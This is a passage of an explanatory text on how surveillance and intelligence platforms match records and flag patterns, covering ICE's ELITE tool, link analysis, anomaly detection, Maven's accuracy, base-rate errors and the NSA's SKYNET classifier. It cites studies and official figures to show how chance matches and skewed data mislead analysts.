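The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that screening agencies had sent tens of thousands of possible watch-list matches to the national Terrorist Screening Center between December 2003 and January 2006. About half were misidentifications, typically of people whose names resembled one on the list. This error rate covers only names that officers had already found similar enough to refer, so it doesn't show how many travellers the matching stopped overall or how many listed people it missed.

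TransUnion, an American credit bureau, made a cruder version of the error. It sold an add-on to its credit reports that compared only first and last names to flag possible matches with the Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other sanctioned people. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez after such an alert. According to the Supreme Court's 2021 judgment in his case, 8,185 people in the lawsuit had misleading alerts in their files, and TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. Checking the birth dates on file would have cleared many of the people flagged.

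Under the US government's Secure Flight programme, airlines must collect each passenger's full name, date of birth and sex, which the Transportation Security Administration compares with the watch list. In the Fellegi-Sunter model, agreement on a full date of birth adds about 13 points to the match score if one in 10,000 pairs of strangers shares a date of birth. Disagreement lowers the score, so it can clear a traveller who only has the same name as someone on the list.

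### The address score in ELITE

ELITE, a Palantir tool for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), matches people to places. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, published in January 2026, describes a map of people whom ICE might deport, with a file on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. According to the user guide, the score depends on the source of the address and how recent it is, and examples include 98.95 and 77.25 out of 100. The sources include the federal health department, and Fortune (2026) reports that this data comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

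404 Media's account of the guide gives no formula, so an officer can't work out why one address scores 98.95 and another 77.25, as the analyst could with Anton's surname and phone. It is also unclear whether the score is a probability. If it were, about 99 in 100 people with a score of 98.95 would live at the address shown, and ICE could test this by checking a sample. A score based only on source and date would also miss cases where a recent address from a reliable agency belongs to another man of the same name.

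The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, plays down the tool's role. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in DHS's 2025 AI inventory, says that language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, that officers check the results, and that the output is not a principal basis for enforcement decisions. The entry doesn't mention the confidence score. The user guide also tells officers to do their own checks before acting, and an ICE officer testified in court that the tool gives only a probability, never 100%.

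That testimony came from a lawsuit over arrests in Oregon in October 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that the judge highlighted testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". The article cites no error rate. Other matches in the same operation were also weak. Officers ran a van's number plate and found that its registered owner was on a target list, then followed the van without confirming who was driving. An officer photographed a woman from the van and searched for her face in another app. The first search returned a "similar person", and the second returned someone else.

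In February 2026 the judge barred ICE from making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the officer first assesses whether the person is likely to escape. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The order doesn't require ICE to disclose how the score works. 404 Media reports that Just Futures Law, a legal group that supports immigrants, has separately sued for unredacted communications between ICE and Palantir about their systems.

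## How patterns are scored and flagged

Once the platform has matched its records, other programs search the people, ships, phones and places in them for anything worth an analyst's attention. Some apply human-written rules or measure how these entities are connected. Others look for unusual behaviour, similarities to past cases, or known objects in images.

### Stored rules and queries

A stored rule is a search that the platform repeats whenever new data arrive. For the Orla Star, the rule might trigger an alert if a tanker's position signal stops for more than six hours within 50 nautical miles of a port under sanctions. The program checks both conditions and outputs yes or no.

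The rule is a complete model explanation of the alert. The analyst can read it to a judge and work out what would have prevented the alert, such as a gap of five hours. She may still have to ask a colleague why the limit is six hours and not eight.

Rules detect only patterns that someone anticipated, and people who know a limit can stay below it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split larger sums into deposits just under that amount. Congress made the splitting itself a crime in 1986. A bank can add a rule for deposits just below the limit, but only after someone has noticed the tactic.

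Bad data cause false alerts and missed ones. If a coastal receiver breaks down, every tanker in its range seems to have switched off its signal. If the port's coordinates are missing, the program can't calculate the distance and may never raise the alert. False alerts also add up as an agency writes more rules. If 200 rules each flag one innocent ship in 10,000, and their errors are independent, about one innocent ship in 50 will trigger at least one rule.

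### Paths, go-betweens and groups

Link analysis treats the platform's data as a network of entities and connections. The simplest calculation finds the shortest path between two entities. The program lists everything linked directly to Anton, then everything linked to those entities, and continues until it reaches the Orla Star. It returns the chain of links, and the analyst can open the record behind each link.

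A short chain is weak evidence by itself. If everyone has 50 contacts and few of them overlap, about 2,500 people are two steps from Anton and about 125,000 are three steps away. Taxi firms and banks shorten chains further because they connect people who have never met. The US National Security Agency could follow phone records three steps from a suspect's number until 2014, when President Obama limited it to two.

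To find go-betweens, analysts use betweenness centrality. For every pair of other people in the network, the program finds the shortest paths between them and calculates what share of those paths runs through a given person. The sum of these shares is the person's betweenness:

B(v) = Σ σst(v) / σst

Here σst is the number of shortest paths between people s and t, and σst(v) is the number of those paths that pass through person v. Suppose four smugglers all know one another, five dock workers all know one another, and Marta is the only connection between the groups. Every path from a smuggler to a dock worker goes through her, so she scores 4 × 5 = 20. If a second go-between had the same contacts, each of them would score 10.

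Marta's score can fall by half because the agency has seized one more phone, although nothing about her has changed. A false merge can do more damage. Suppose Marta doesn't exist and the two groups have no contact, but the matching software merges a smuggler with a dock worker of the same name. The merged entry now lies on every path between the other three smugglers and the other four dock workers, so it scores 12 and becomes the most prominent entry on the chart. Each of the two real men would score 0.

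Community detection divides a network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. A common measure of how good a division is, called modularity, is the share of links inside the groups minus the share expected if the links were random but everyone kept the same number of them. For example, if there are two groups of four people, everyone knows everyone else in their own group, and one phone call links the groups, then 12 of the 13 links (92%) are inside the groups. Random links would put about 50% there, so the modularity is 0.42. Treating all eight people as a single group gives 0. The software tries many divisions and keeps the one with the highest modularity it finds.

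This procedure usually assigns everyone to a group, even a man who only delivers pizza to the smugglers. In a large network it also tends to merge small groups into bigger ones, so a cell of five can end up in a group of hundreds. Some programs go through the network in random order, so a second run may put Anton in a different group. The analyst can see that Anton belongs to "group 14" and list his contacts there, but no single record explains the group's boundary because it depends on the whole network.

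### Predicting a missing link

Link prediction ranks pairs of people who have no recorded connection by how likely they are to have one. A simple program would count each pair's shared contacts. Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar proposed a better measure in 2003, in a study of friendships among students with home pages at Stanford and MIT. Applied to contacts, their score adds 1/ln(n) for each shared contact, where n is the number of contacts that person or firm has, so a shared contact with many connections counts for less.

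Suppose Anton and a dock foreman have never called each other, but both have called the same mechanic, café and taxi firm.

| Shared contact | Number of contacts | Points added | Pairs of people who share this contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 3 | 0.91 | 3 |
| Café | 40 | 0.27 | 780 |
| Taxi firm | 3,000 | 0.12 | 4,498,500 |

The taxi firm should count for little because it links nearly 4.5 million pairs of callers, almost none of whom know each other. The mechanic has only three contacts, so it is more surprising that two of them are Anton and the foreman. The total score for Anton and the foreman is 1.3, and about 70% of it comes from the mechanic. The analyst can read this calculation line by line, as she could with the points in the Fellegi-Sunter model.

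The logarithm is a mild correction, though. The taxi firm connects about 1.5 million times as many pairs as the mechanic does, yet it counts for about a seventh as much. Two strangers in the same town who both call thirty firms of that size would score 3.7, slightly more than two men who share four such mechanics. Some programs use 1/n instead, which makes the mechanic count a thousand times as much as the taxi firm.

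The formula also uses the number of contacts in the database, which may be far below the real number. If the agency knows the taxi firm's phone number only from three seized phones, the firm has three contacts in the database and adds 0.91 to the total. The analyst should therefore find out who or what a shared contact is before giving it any weight. The total isn't a probability and has no upper limit.

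### Departures from a pattern of life

Analysts call the routine of a person, vehicle or place its pattern of life. Anomaly detection builds a model of this routine from past data and scores how far new behaviour departs from it, so nobody has to describe the suspicious behaviour in advance.

The simplest models compare activity with an average. Suppose phone 4417 makes 6 calls a day on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varies) of 2. A day with 14 calls is then 4 standard deviations above the average. If daily calls followed a bell curve, this would happen on about one day in 30,000. But people often make calls in bursts, so that assumption is probably false. Without it, we can only be sure that such days are no more common than 1 in 17. The analyst can still use the fact that the phone made 14 calls instead of its usual 6.

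Whether a pattern is flagged also depends on what the software compares it with. A night nurse's drive home at six in the morning is unusual compared with her neighbours' routines but not with her own. IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* argues that a model of normal movement has to distinguish times of day, days of the week, weeks of the year and types of people. A new phone has no history, so the software can compare it only with other phones.

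More elaborate detectors model whole days. *IBAD* (Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi, 2026) describes one whose model of normal life is easy to read. The software divides each day into time slots, labels each slot with an activity such as home, work or school, and finds a few typical days that can be mixed to describe most real ones. It found six in an American travel survey, including a nine-to-five working day, a school day and a day at home. It predicts a person's mix for a given date from their earlier days. The anomaly score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted mixes, which is the sum, over the typical days, of actual share × ln(actual share / predicted share).

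Suppose the program predicts that Anton's Tuesday will be 70% working day, 25% leisure day and 5% day at home. If the actual shares are 60%, 35% and 5%, the score is 0.03. If they are 5%, 25% and 70%, the score is 1.7. The analyst can see that a day at home replaced a day at work, but not whether Anton was ill or in hiding.

Azarijoo and colleagues had no labels for real changes in behaviour in either of their two test datasets, so they created anomalies by replacing one day in a person's record with a different day from the same person or from someone else. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many alerts are right as an analyst works down the ranked list. Their method scored 0.06 to 0.15 for simulated residents of Los Angeles and 0.07 to 0.12 for 70 real people in Beijing. At these levels, most of the alerts an analyst reads would be false. Isolation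 Forest, a general method from 2008 that measures how few random splits of the data separate a case from the rest, did about as well on the simulated residents (0.07 to 0.14).

### HAYSTAC and the published tests

American intelligence agencies want to detect anomalies on a much larger scale. In May 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) announced HAYSTAC (Hidden Activity Signal and Trajectory Anomaly Characterization), a research programme on movement patterns around the world (ODNI, *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns*, 2023). ODNI's research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), runs the programme.

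IARPA's *HAYSTAC* describes a series of contests. Teams simulate the daily movements of a population and insert the movements of people engaged in a particular activity, and rival teams try to find the inserted movements. IARPA wants the systems to identify 80% of the anomalous activity and to generate normal-looking movement of which only 10% is detectable. The plan covers 44 months, and the main contractors are Deloitte Consulting and Novateur Research Solutions. *Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction* (2024) describes a system from the programme that generates realistic movements. Its developers deployed the system for independent government testing.

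An 80% detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. IARPA says it measures false alarms, but its public summary gives no target for them and no results from the contests. The closest published evidence comes from research IARPA funded.

*NUMOSIM* (Stanford, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight weeks in the lives of 200,000 people in Los Angeles. In one of its anomalies, a person who normally arrives at an elementary school at about 7:30 a.m. leaves home before 2 a.m., spends almost eleven hours at a business, and reaches the school at 2 p.m. Three neural-network detectors, originally built for buses and taxis, were no better than guessing at finding the people with anomalies. Their average precision was 0.0016 to 0.0019, and guessing would score about 0.0019, the share of people with an anomaly. A simple test of whether people had changed how often they visited each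 place scored 0.016, more than eight times as high. An analyst can understand its results ("four visits this month, none last month"), but nearly all of its alerts would still be false.

Later detectors scored much higher. In *Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (2026), Rahman, Gudavalli and colleagues arranged each person's movements in a grid with a row for each day and a column for each time of day, so that their neural network could compare ten o'clock this Tuesday with ten o'clock on every other day. On data from the Los Angeles simulation, it scored 0.65 for identifying people with anomalies and 0.59 for identifying when the anomalies occurred, on a measure similar to average precision. But it was trained on labelled anomalies, which the detectors in the 2024 test didn't have.

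The same network scored a perfect 1.00 for finding people with anomalies in a detailed simulation of Tokyo. A separate team had inserted the anomalies under rules it kept secret. However, about 46% of the simulated people had an anomaly, far more than an agency could expect in a real city. The network's output marks days and times, so an analyst would know when to look but not which feature of the movement raised the score.

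Some anomalies are visible only when the software analyses several people together. In *CoBAD*, Wen, Cao and Akoglu (2025) tested a detector on simulated, unconnected people who suddenly appeared in the same place. Each person's day might look ordinary by itself. These tests also used simulated data because no large set of real movements was labelled for this kind of behaviour.

A detector that compares people or ships only with their own past will miss wrongdoing that has become routine. If the Orla Star has switched off its signal on every voyage for three years, the gap is part of its pattern of life. A smuggler can also evade such a detector by changing habits slowly, so that each week resembles the one before. Comparing the tanker with similar ships helps, unless many of them are smuggling too.

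### Classifiers and the shortage of labelled cases

A supervised classifier learns from cases that people have labelled, such as ships that inspectors caught carrying sanctioned oil and ships they found clean. Engineers describe each ship by a set of features, and the software finds the weights that best separate the two groups.

The Orla Star's score of 87 out of 100 could come from logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Suppose the calculation starts at −4.0 and adds 0.3 for each hour without a signal, 2.0 for a position near a sanctioned port and 0.6 for a change of flag in the past year. After eleven hours, the total is −4.0 + 3.3 + 2.0 + 0.6 = 1.9. The formula 1/(1 + e^−1.9) converts this to 0.87. The length of the gap and the distance from the port added the most to the score, which matches the alert.

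The analyst can read every term, but the score doesn't necessarily mean that 87% of such tankers carry sanctioned oil. If half the ships in the training data were smuggling but only one in a thousand ships at sea is, the score will be far too high. Other classifiers combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of weights, so she would need a separate explanation tool to find out which features affected the score.

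Intelligence agencies seldom have many confirmed cases for training a classifier. An agency might know of 40 tankers that carried sanctioned oil, all caught in ports with inspectors present. A classifier trained on those cases could learn the features of the ports instead of the signs of smuggling. Tankers that smuggled oil without being caught may also be labelled clean in the training data, which teaches the classifier to clear similar ships. The National Security Agency's SKYNET programme had a similar shortage of confirmed cases when it searched phone records for couriers.

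Software can learn the wrong pattern from its training data. *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021), an article from PNNL, a US government laboratory that works on detecting nuclear explosions, describes a program that researchers trained to tell huskies from wolves. Most of the huskies in the training pictures were indoors and most of the wolves outdoors, so the program learned to recognise the background and failed on new photographs.

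Preece and Cerutti (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, add that military data are often noisy and incomplete, and that adversaries try to deceive the software. Having few cases also makes a classifier hard to test. If the agency sets aside 10 of its 40 smugglers and the classifier finds 9, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 55% to almost 100%.

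### Recognising objects in images, and how accurate Maven is

Object recognition applies supervised learning to images. People draw boxes around vehicles, ships or launchers in thousands of images and label each box. A neural network adjusts its weights until its boxes and labels agree with theirs. Given a new image, it returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the software hides those that score below a chosen cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces false detections but also hides more real objects.

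Project Maven develops such models, and the Maven Smart System displays what they detect. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, detected objects appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are old. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The neural network used to search for missile sites in China did better, but its targets were large, fixed installations.

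The "60%" figure is also hard to interpret. Suppose a set of images contains 100 vehicles. A program that finds 60 of them and makes no false detections has found 60% of the vehicles. If another program finds 95 but also labels 63 rocks and sheds as vehicles, about 60% of its detections are correct. An analyst would have to search for missed vehicles with the first program and remove false detections with the second.

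The confidence score beside a box can be badly wrong too. Military Times reports that an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, while its confidence score was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed unsuitable training data and called the program "confidently wrong". Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the same outlet that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

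More recent figures from officials measure speed. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that the time between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80%. He credited better models and more computing power. The 80% figure doesn't show whether detection also became more accurate.

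Whitworth said analysts still look for corroboration before they confirm a target. He also wanted Maven to move from finding specified objects to finding anomalies, such as an enemy truck in an unexpected place or a sudden rise or drop in activity at a weapons plant. MeriTalk reports that the NGA has begun to accredit imagery models against criteria for accuracy, reliability and security, and to document them on a standard "model card". The agency had accredited two models when Whitworth described the scheme.

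An analyst can often check the result of object recognition by looking at the picture, which is an advantage over the other methods. If a tank is clearly visible, she doesn't need to know how the network found it. With a blurred shape or a radar image, she may have only the label and the confidence score, and neither shows which pixels influenced the result.

### Comparing the methods

Platforms can combine these methods in a single alert. An image model might find a ship that isn't sending a signal, an anomaly detector might score the gap in the ship's signal, and a stored rule might raise an alert for any score above 80. The analyst can read the rule but may not be able to see how the score was calculated.

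| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss | What the analyst can read without extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored rules | Someone who can describe the behaviour in advance | New methods, and behaviour just inside the limits | The whole rule and the values that met it |
| Shortest paths | Correctly matched records and reliable links | Connections that nobody recorded | Every step in the chain |
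| Betweenness and communities | A fairly complete network | Go-betweens with few recorded contacts, and small groups | The score or group, and the links around a person, but no short reason for the result |
| Adamic-Adar score | Realistic contact counts | People who deliberately share no contacts | The points from each shared contact |
| Anomaly detection | A long history or a suitable comparison group | Wrongdoing that is routine or changes slowly | From a full comparison of usual and actual behaviour to a bare score |
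| Supervised classifiers | Many labelled cases that resemble the new ones | Types of case missing from the training data | Every weight in a simple model, and only a score from a complex one |
| Object recognition | Thousands of labelled images from similar conditions | Camouflaged objects, and objects in bad weather or from unfamiliar angles | A box, a label, a confidence score and the image itself |

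## Why a detected pattern is not yet an explanation

A technically correct finding can still mislead. Suppose the platform has joined the right records and calculated the right score, and phone 4417 does go silent whenever the Orla Star is in port. The analyst still doesn't know whether the phone's owner has anything to do with the ship. The silences and the port visits may coincide by chance, or something else may cause both. The agency may also have noticed the pattern only because it was already watching this phone and this port.

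### Coincidences among many comparisons

A search through enough data will find striking patterns that are due only to chance. The textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, by Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, calculates how many would turn up in an invented police search. The police believe that plotters meet at hotels, so they look for pairs of people who were at the same hotel on two different days. The records cover a billion people over 1,000 days. Each person spends one day in 100 at a hotel, and there are 100,000 hotels with room for 100 people each. The example assumes that nobody is plotting and that everyone picks days and hotels at random.

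1. The chance that two given people are both at a hotel on a given day is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
2. The chance that they are at the same one of the 100,000 hotels is 0.0001 / 100,000 = 10⁻⁹.
3. The chance that this happens on two given days is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁸.
4. A billion people form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and 1,000 days form about 5 × 10⁵ pairs of days.
5. The expected number of suspicious pairs is 5 × 10¹⁷ × 5 × 10⁵ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 250,000.

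If ten pairs of real plotters were hidden in the data, the police would have to investigate half a million innocent people to find them. The rule for avoiding this, Bonferroni's principle, is to first calculate how many hits random data would produce. If that number is much larger than the number of real cases, almost every hit will be false.

If the police look for pairs who were at the same hotel on three days instead of two, the expected number of chance pairs falls from 250,000 to about 0.08. But people don't choose hotels at random. Married couples, flight crews and sales teams often share hotels, so the police would still get a long list of innocent pairs.

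Coincidental matches are far more common when a rule accepts any combination of warning signs. Suppose an agency lists 20 signs, and each applies to 5% of innocent people independently of the others. If the agency names three signs in advance, about 1,250 out of 10 million innocent people will show all three. If any three of the 20 are enough, about 755,000 will match. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical study of such rules, likewise concludes that chance matches soon far outnumber real ones. An analyst who reads "three indicators matched" should therefore ask how many indicators the software tried.

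### When the thing sought is rare

Even a very good test produces mostly false alerts if it looks for something rare. Suppose an agency screens 10 million people, 100 of whom are couriers for a terrorist group. Its test detects 90% of the couriers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The test therefore flags 90 couriers and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct. Yet the agency could truthfully call the test 99.9% accurate, because it gives the right answer for 99.9% of the people screened.

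The cause is the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is in the population. Here it is 1 in 100,000, so the starting odds are very low, as they were for Anton among ten million travellers. An alert multiplies those odds by 900 (0.9 / 0.001), which raises them only to about 1 to 111.

A second test can help a great deal if, for example, it also detects 90% of couriers, wrongly flags 1% of other people, and makes its errors independently of the first.

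| Stage | Couriers | Innocent people | Share who are couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone screened | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first test | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Also flagged by an independent second test | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| Also flagged by a source that copies the first | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |

The second test cut the number of innocent people flagged by a factor of 100 but missed nine more couriers. A second source that copies the first, as in circular reporting, adds nothing. Partial copying is harder to notice. If both tests react to frequent trips to the border, a lorry driver who triggers one will often trigger the other. If half of the 10,000 innocent people also trigger the second test, fewer than 2% of the remaining alerts are correct.

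The agency also has to guess the base rate, since it doesn't know how many couriers there are. If 1,000 of the 10 million people were couriers, about 8% of the first test's alerts would be right, but if only ten were, the share would be 0.09%. The score on the analyst's screen could be the same in both cases.

### A third factor behind both

Two things can also occur together because they have the same cause. Suppose contraband turns up at a port twice as often on nights when a dock foreman makes many phone calls. Large ships could account for both the calls and the contraband, without the foreman being involved in smuggling. In that case, the link disappears when the analyst looks separately at nights with and without a large ship in port.

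| | Nights with many calls | Nights with few calls |
|---|---|---|
| Large ship in port | contraband on 16 of 40 (40%) | contraband on 4 of 10 (40%) |
| No large ship | contraband on 1 of 10 (10%) | contraband on 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All nights | contraband on 17 of 50 (34%) | contraband on 8 of 50 (16%) |

Once the analyst accounts for ship size, the foreman's calls no longer predict smuggling. Large ships give him more to organise and smugglers more places to hide things. The correlation is real, and customs officers could use it to decide which nights to search, but arresting the foreman wouldn't reduce the smuggling. The analyst could discover this only because the platform held a record of ship arrivals, and she can't check for a cause that nobody recorded.

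### Records that reflect where the agency looked

Agencies don't watch everyone equally. Suppose two towns have 10,000 phones each, and smugglers own 1% of the phones in both. The agency has good access to the northern town's phone company and examines every phone there, but it can examine only 1,000 in the southern town. If it recognises every smuggler's phone it examines, it finds 100 in the north and 10 in the south. A map of these phones will make smuggling look ten times as common in the north. A classifier that counts unexamined phones as innocent will make the same mistake.

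One inquiry also tends to make the next one possible. The US National Research Council's report *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) notes that investigators may need information to get a search warrant, which brings in more information. A person's file may be thin simply because nobody investigated them.

Suspicion can shape the records even when it is mistaken. Suppose a border officer questions a traveller because his name resembles a suspect's, finds nothing and files a report. On the traveller's next trip, another officer sees the report and questions him again. After six trips he has six reports, and a program that counts border incidents will rank him above travellers whom nobody has stopped, even though all six reports result from the similar name. It would help if each report recorded that the officer found nothing and if the program used that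 entry.

### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) ran into several of these problems in SKYNET, its search for suspects in Pakistani phone records. According to slides leaked by Edward Snowden and published by The Intercept as *SKYNET* (2015), the programme combined data on travel, location and daily routines to find "patterns of suspect activity". An analyst could ask who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month and whom they called on arrival. The software also looked for people who only received calls, often switched off their phones, or kept changing SIM cards or handsets.

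A second set of slides published by The Intercept, dated June 2012, describes an experiment to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The NSA's researchers started with the phones of seven known couriers and wanted to find others that "behave similarly" among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan. They described each phone by 80 features. Their best classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. To test it, they left out one courier at a time, trained it on the rest, and checked whether it could pick out the omitted courier's phone from 100,000 random phones, whose users they assumed to be innocent.

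They set each method's threshold so that it missed half of the couriers, then measured how many of the other phones it flagged. They also counted how many of the top-ranked phones among the 55 million were already "tasked", meaning the NSA was targeting them for surveillance. The table gives the results from the ACLU's *SKYNET*, a more legible copy of the same slides.

| Method | Other phones flagged | Tasked phones in the top 500 | Tasked phones in the top 100 |
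|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | not given | not given |
| Random forest trained on known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest with extra phones from earlier reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

In a population of 55 million, a false-alarm rate of 0.008% would wrongly flag about 4,400 phones, and a rate of 0.18% would wrongly flag 99,000. Nobody outside the NSA knows how many couriers there were. If there were 100 and the classifier found half of them, about one alert in 90 would be right at the lower rate. The detection rate is also uncertain because it is based on only seven couriers.

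The extra training phones came from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". The researchers kept only the phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so the classifier would learn that couriers travel in interesting ways partly because the researchers had picked phones that did. Adding these phones reduced false alarms, but the classifier's score for ranking known couriers near the top fell slightly, from about 1/10 to 1/14.

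The top 500 phones included 21 that the NSA had tasked, about 33 times as many as chance would produce, and the researchers took this as a sign that their method was promising. But the NSA had tasked those phones because someone already suspected their users, so the result could also mean that the classifier had learned to reproduce the analysts' suspicions. The other 479 phones might have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to people who travelled a lot for other reasons.

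Among phones that had been to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide noted his employer and listed him as a member of al-Qaeda. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that he has "absolutely" denied this. He often travelled to areas with militants to interview them for his work. In one sense the classifier worked, since the researchers had asked for people who move like couriers, but its score couldn't distinguish an al-Qaeda courier from a journalist covering the group.

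How the US government used the scores is disputed. In *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, Grothoff and Porup (2016) suggest that bad scores may have led to thousands of deaths in drone strikes. They quote a former head of the NSA and CIA who said that "we kill people based on metadata". Patrick Ball, a data scientist who has testified before war crimes tribunals, told them that the way the NSA trained the classifier made its results scientifically unsound.

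Ball's criticism of the method is stronger than the claim about deaths. The slides on the courier experiment describe its results as preliminary, and neither set of slides mentions a strike. In the other set, a "human in the loop" evaluates the travel reports and decides which deserve priority. An agency may also prefer to follow a courier, hoping to find the leader he works for. A score could still have contributed to a decision to kill someone. SPYSCAPE reports that a judge dismissed a related lawsuit by the American Bilal Abdul Kareem after the government invoked state secrets, and that the NSA did not answer questions about whether it still uses the program.

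### The argument over predicting terrorism

Americans had argued about such searches long before the leak. After the September 2001 attacks, the Defense Department began Total Information Awareness, a programme to look for signs of terrorism in data such as card payments, hotel records and travel bookings. Congress cut off its funding in 2003 over privacy concerns, but other agencies kept similar projects going.

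Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued that predictive data mining could not work against terrorism. Jonas, a chief scientist at IBM who specialised in entity resolution, did not oppose joining databases. Their first reason was that there are too few examples to learn from. Card companies can train a fraud model on many thousands of cases a year, while major terrorist attacks are rare and differ from one another. Their second reason was the low base rate of terrorists in the population. If a test with a 1% error rate screened 300 million Americans, it would flag about 3 million innocent people. They thought searching for anything unusual would work no better, because terrorists could evade it by behaving normally.

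Some researchers favour starting from a known suspect and following the links. In August 2001, American officials knew that two men with ties to al-Qaeda, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had entered the country. Al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. The future hijackers shared flats, phone numbers, a frequent flyer number and credit cards, so investigators who found these two could have found others.

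The National Research Council's committee agreed that software can't identify terrorists by itself, because unusual patterns mostly have harmless causes and the false leads would exhaust any team of investigators. But it thought analysts could usefully search for patterns from past plots, or for the steps an attack on a particular target would require. The results should help decide where to send scarce investigators, but nobody should be arrested, searched or denied a right because of them alone.

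Taipale went further in his testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He argued that a search is worthwhile if it has any appreciable "lift", meaning that the people it selects include a higher share of real cases than the population does. He said the lack of past attacks matters less because software can look for more common activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft, weapons purchases and visits to training camps. Separate models for each activity could support one another, much as the second test did with the couriers. If terrorists change their behaviour to avoid detection, that change may itself be visible, which is why British troops in Northern Ireland watched the side roads near their roadblocks.

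Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, had already complained that most critics assumed an unrealistically simple system. They simulated a more realistic one and substantially improved its accuracy and its effect on privacy, but the system was hypothetical. In written answers after the Senate hearing, Harper (2007) called the evidence for data mining against terrorism "not very good" and said that its supporters had to prove that it works.

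An example that Jonas and Harper use against data mining also illustrates Taipale's point. Days after the September 2001 attacks, Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, searched American records for people who might have ties to terrorists. He selected partly by ethnicity and religion and got 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. More than 99% of the list was wrong, but it contained about 66,000 times as many hijackers as a random list of 1,200 Americans would on average. This is still weak evidence for prediction, because Asher made the list after the attack, when much was already known about the hijackers, and nobody has shown that he could have made it a month earlier.

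### What a wrong alert costs

A 99% error rate or a large lift is not enough to decide whether an agency should use a list. Stanford CIS (2006), a law school centre on technology, asked in a commentary whether data mining narrows the leads enough to save investigators' time, and whether society can tolerate the false positives. Schneier (2006), in *Data Mining for Terrorists*, noted that card companies can tolerate false positives such as a blocked card.

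The trade-off can be written as a formula. Let p be the chance that an alert is right, B the benefit of acting on a true alert, and H the harm of acting on a false one. Acting does more good than harm only if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

After the first test in the courier example, the odds were 1 to 111, so B must be more than 111 times H. The ratio of B to H depends on what the agency does next.

- **Reading a file.** If each alert takes 20 minutes, all 10,090 take about 3,400 hours, or roughly two years' work for one analyst. An agency might well accept that for a chance to find 90 couriers. A pattern with a proven lift is enough to decide which files to read first.
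- **Round-the-clock surveillance.** If it takes 20 officers to follow one person, following everyone would take about 200,000 officers. After the second test, 181 people remain and the agency would need about 3,600. It therefore needs independent support for an alert before it sends out a team.
- **Arrest or an attack.** Even after the second test, 100 of the 181 people are innocent. The agency needs evidence about what the particular person did.

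Jonas and Harper propose a stricter test for investigating anyone on the basis of a pattern. The person's behaviour must be consistent with planning an attack and not with any common lawful activity. Zaidan's travel would have failed this test, because reporters make such trips too.

Jonas and Harper's arithmetic is therefore a strong argument against surveillance or arrest based on a pattern alone, but a weaker one against using a pattern to sort a reading list. Taipale accepts this limit, since he wants the results to start inquiries and never to serve as proof of guilt. His side still has no measured lift on real cases.

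Directing attention can also do harm. Jonas and Harper warn that false leads take time away from leads about known suspects. The National Research Council's committee adds that analysts can't check who on a list is innocent without looking into innocent people's private records. If the platform records each time an analyst looks someone up, a later program may count that record as a sign of suspicion, as with the traveller and his six border reports.

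### From correlation to explanation

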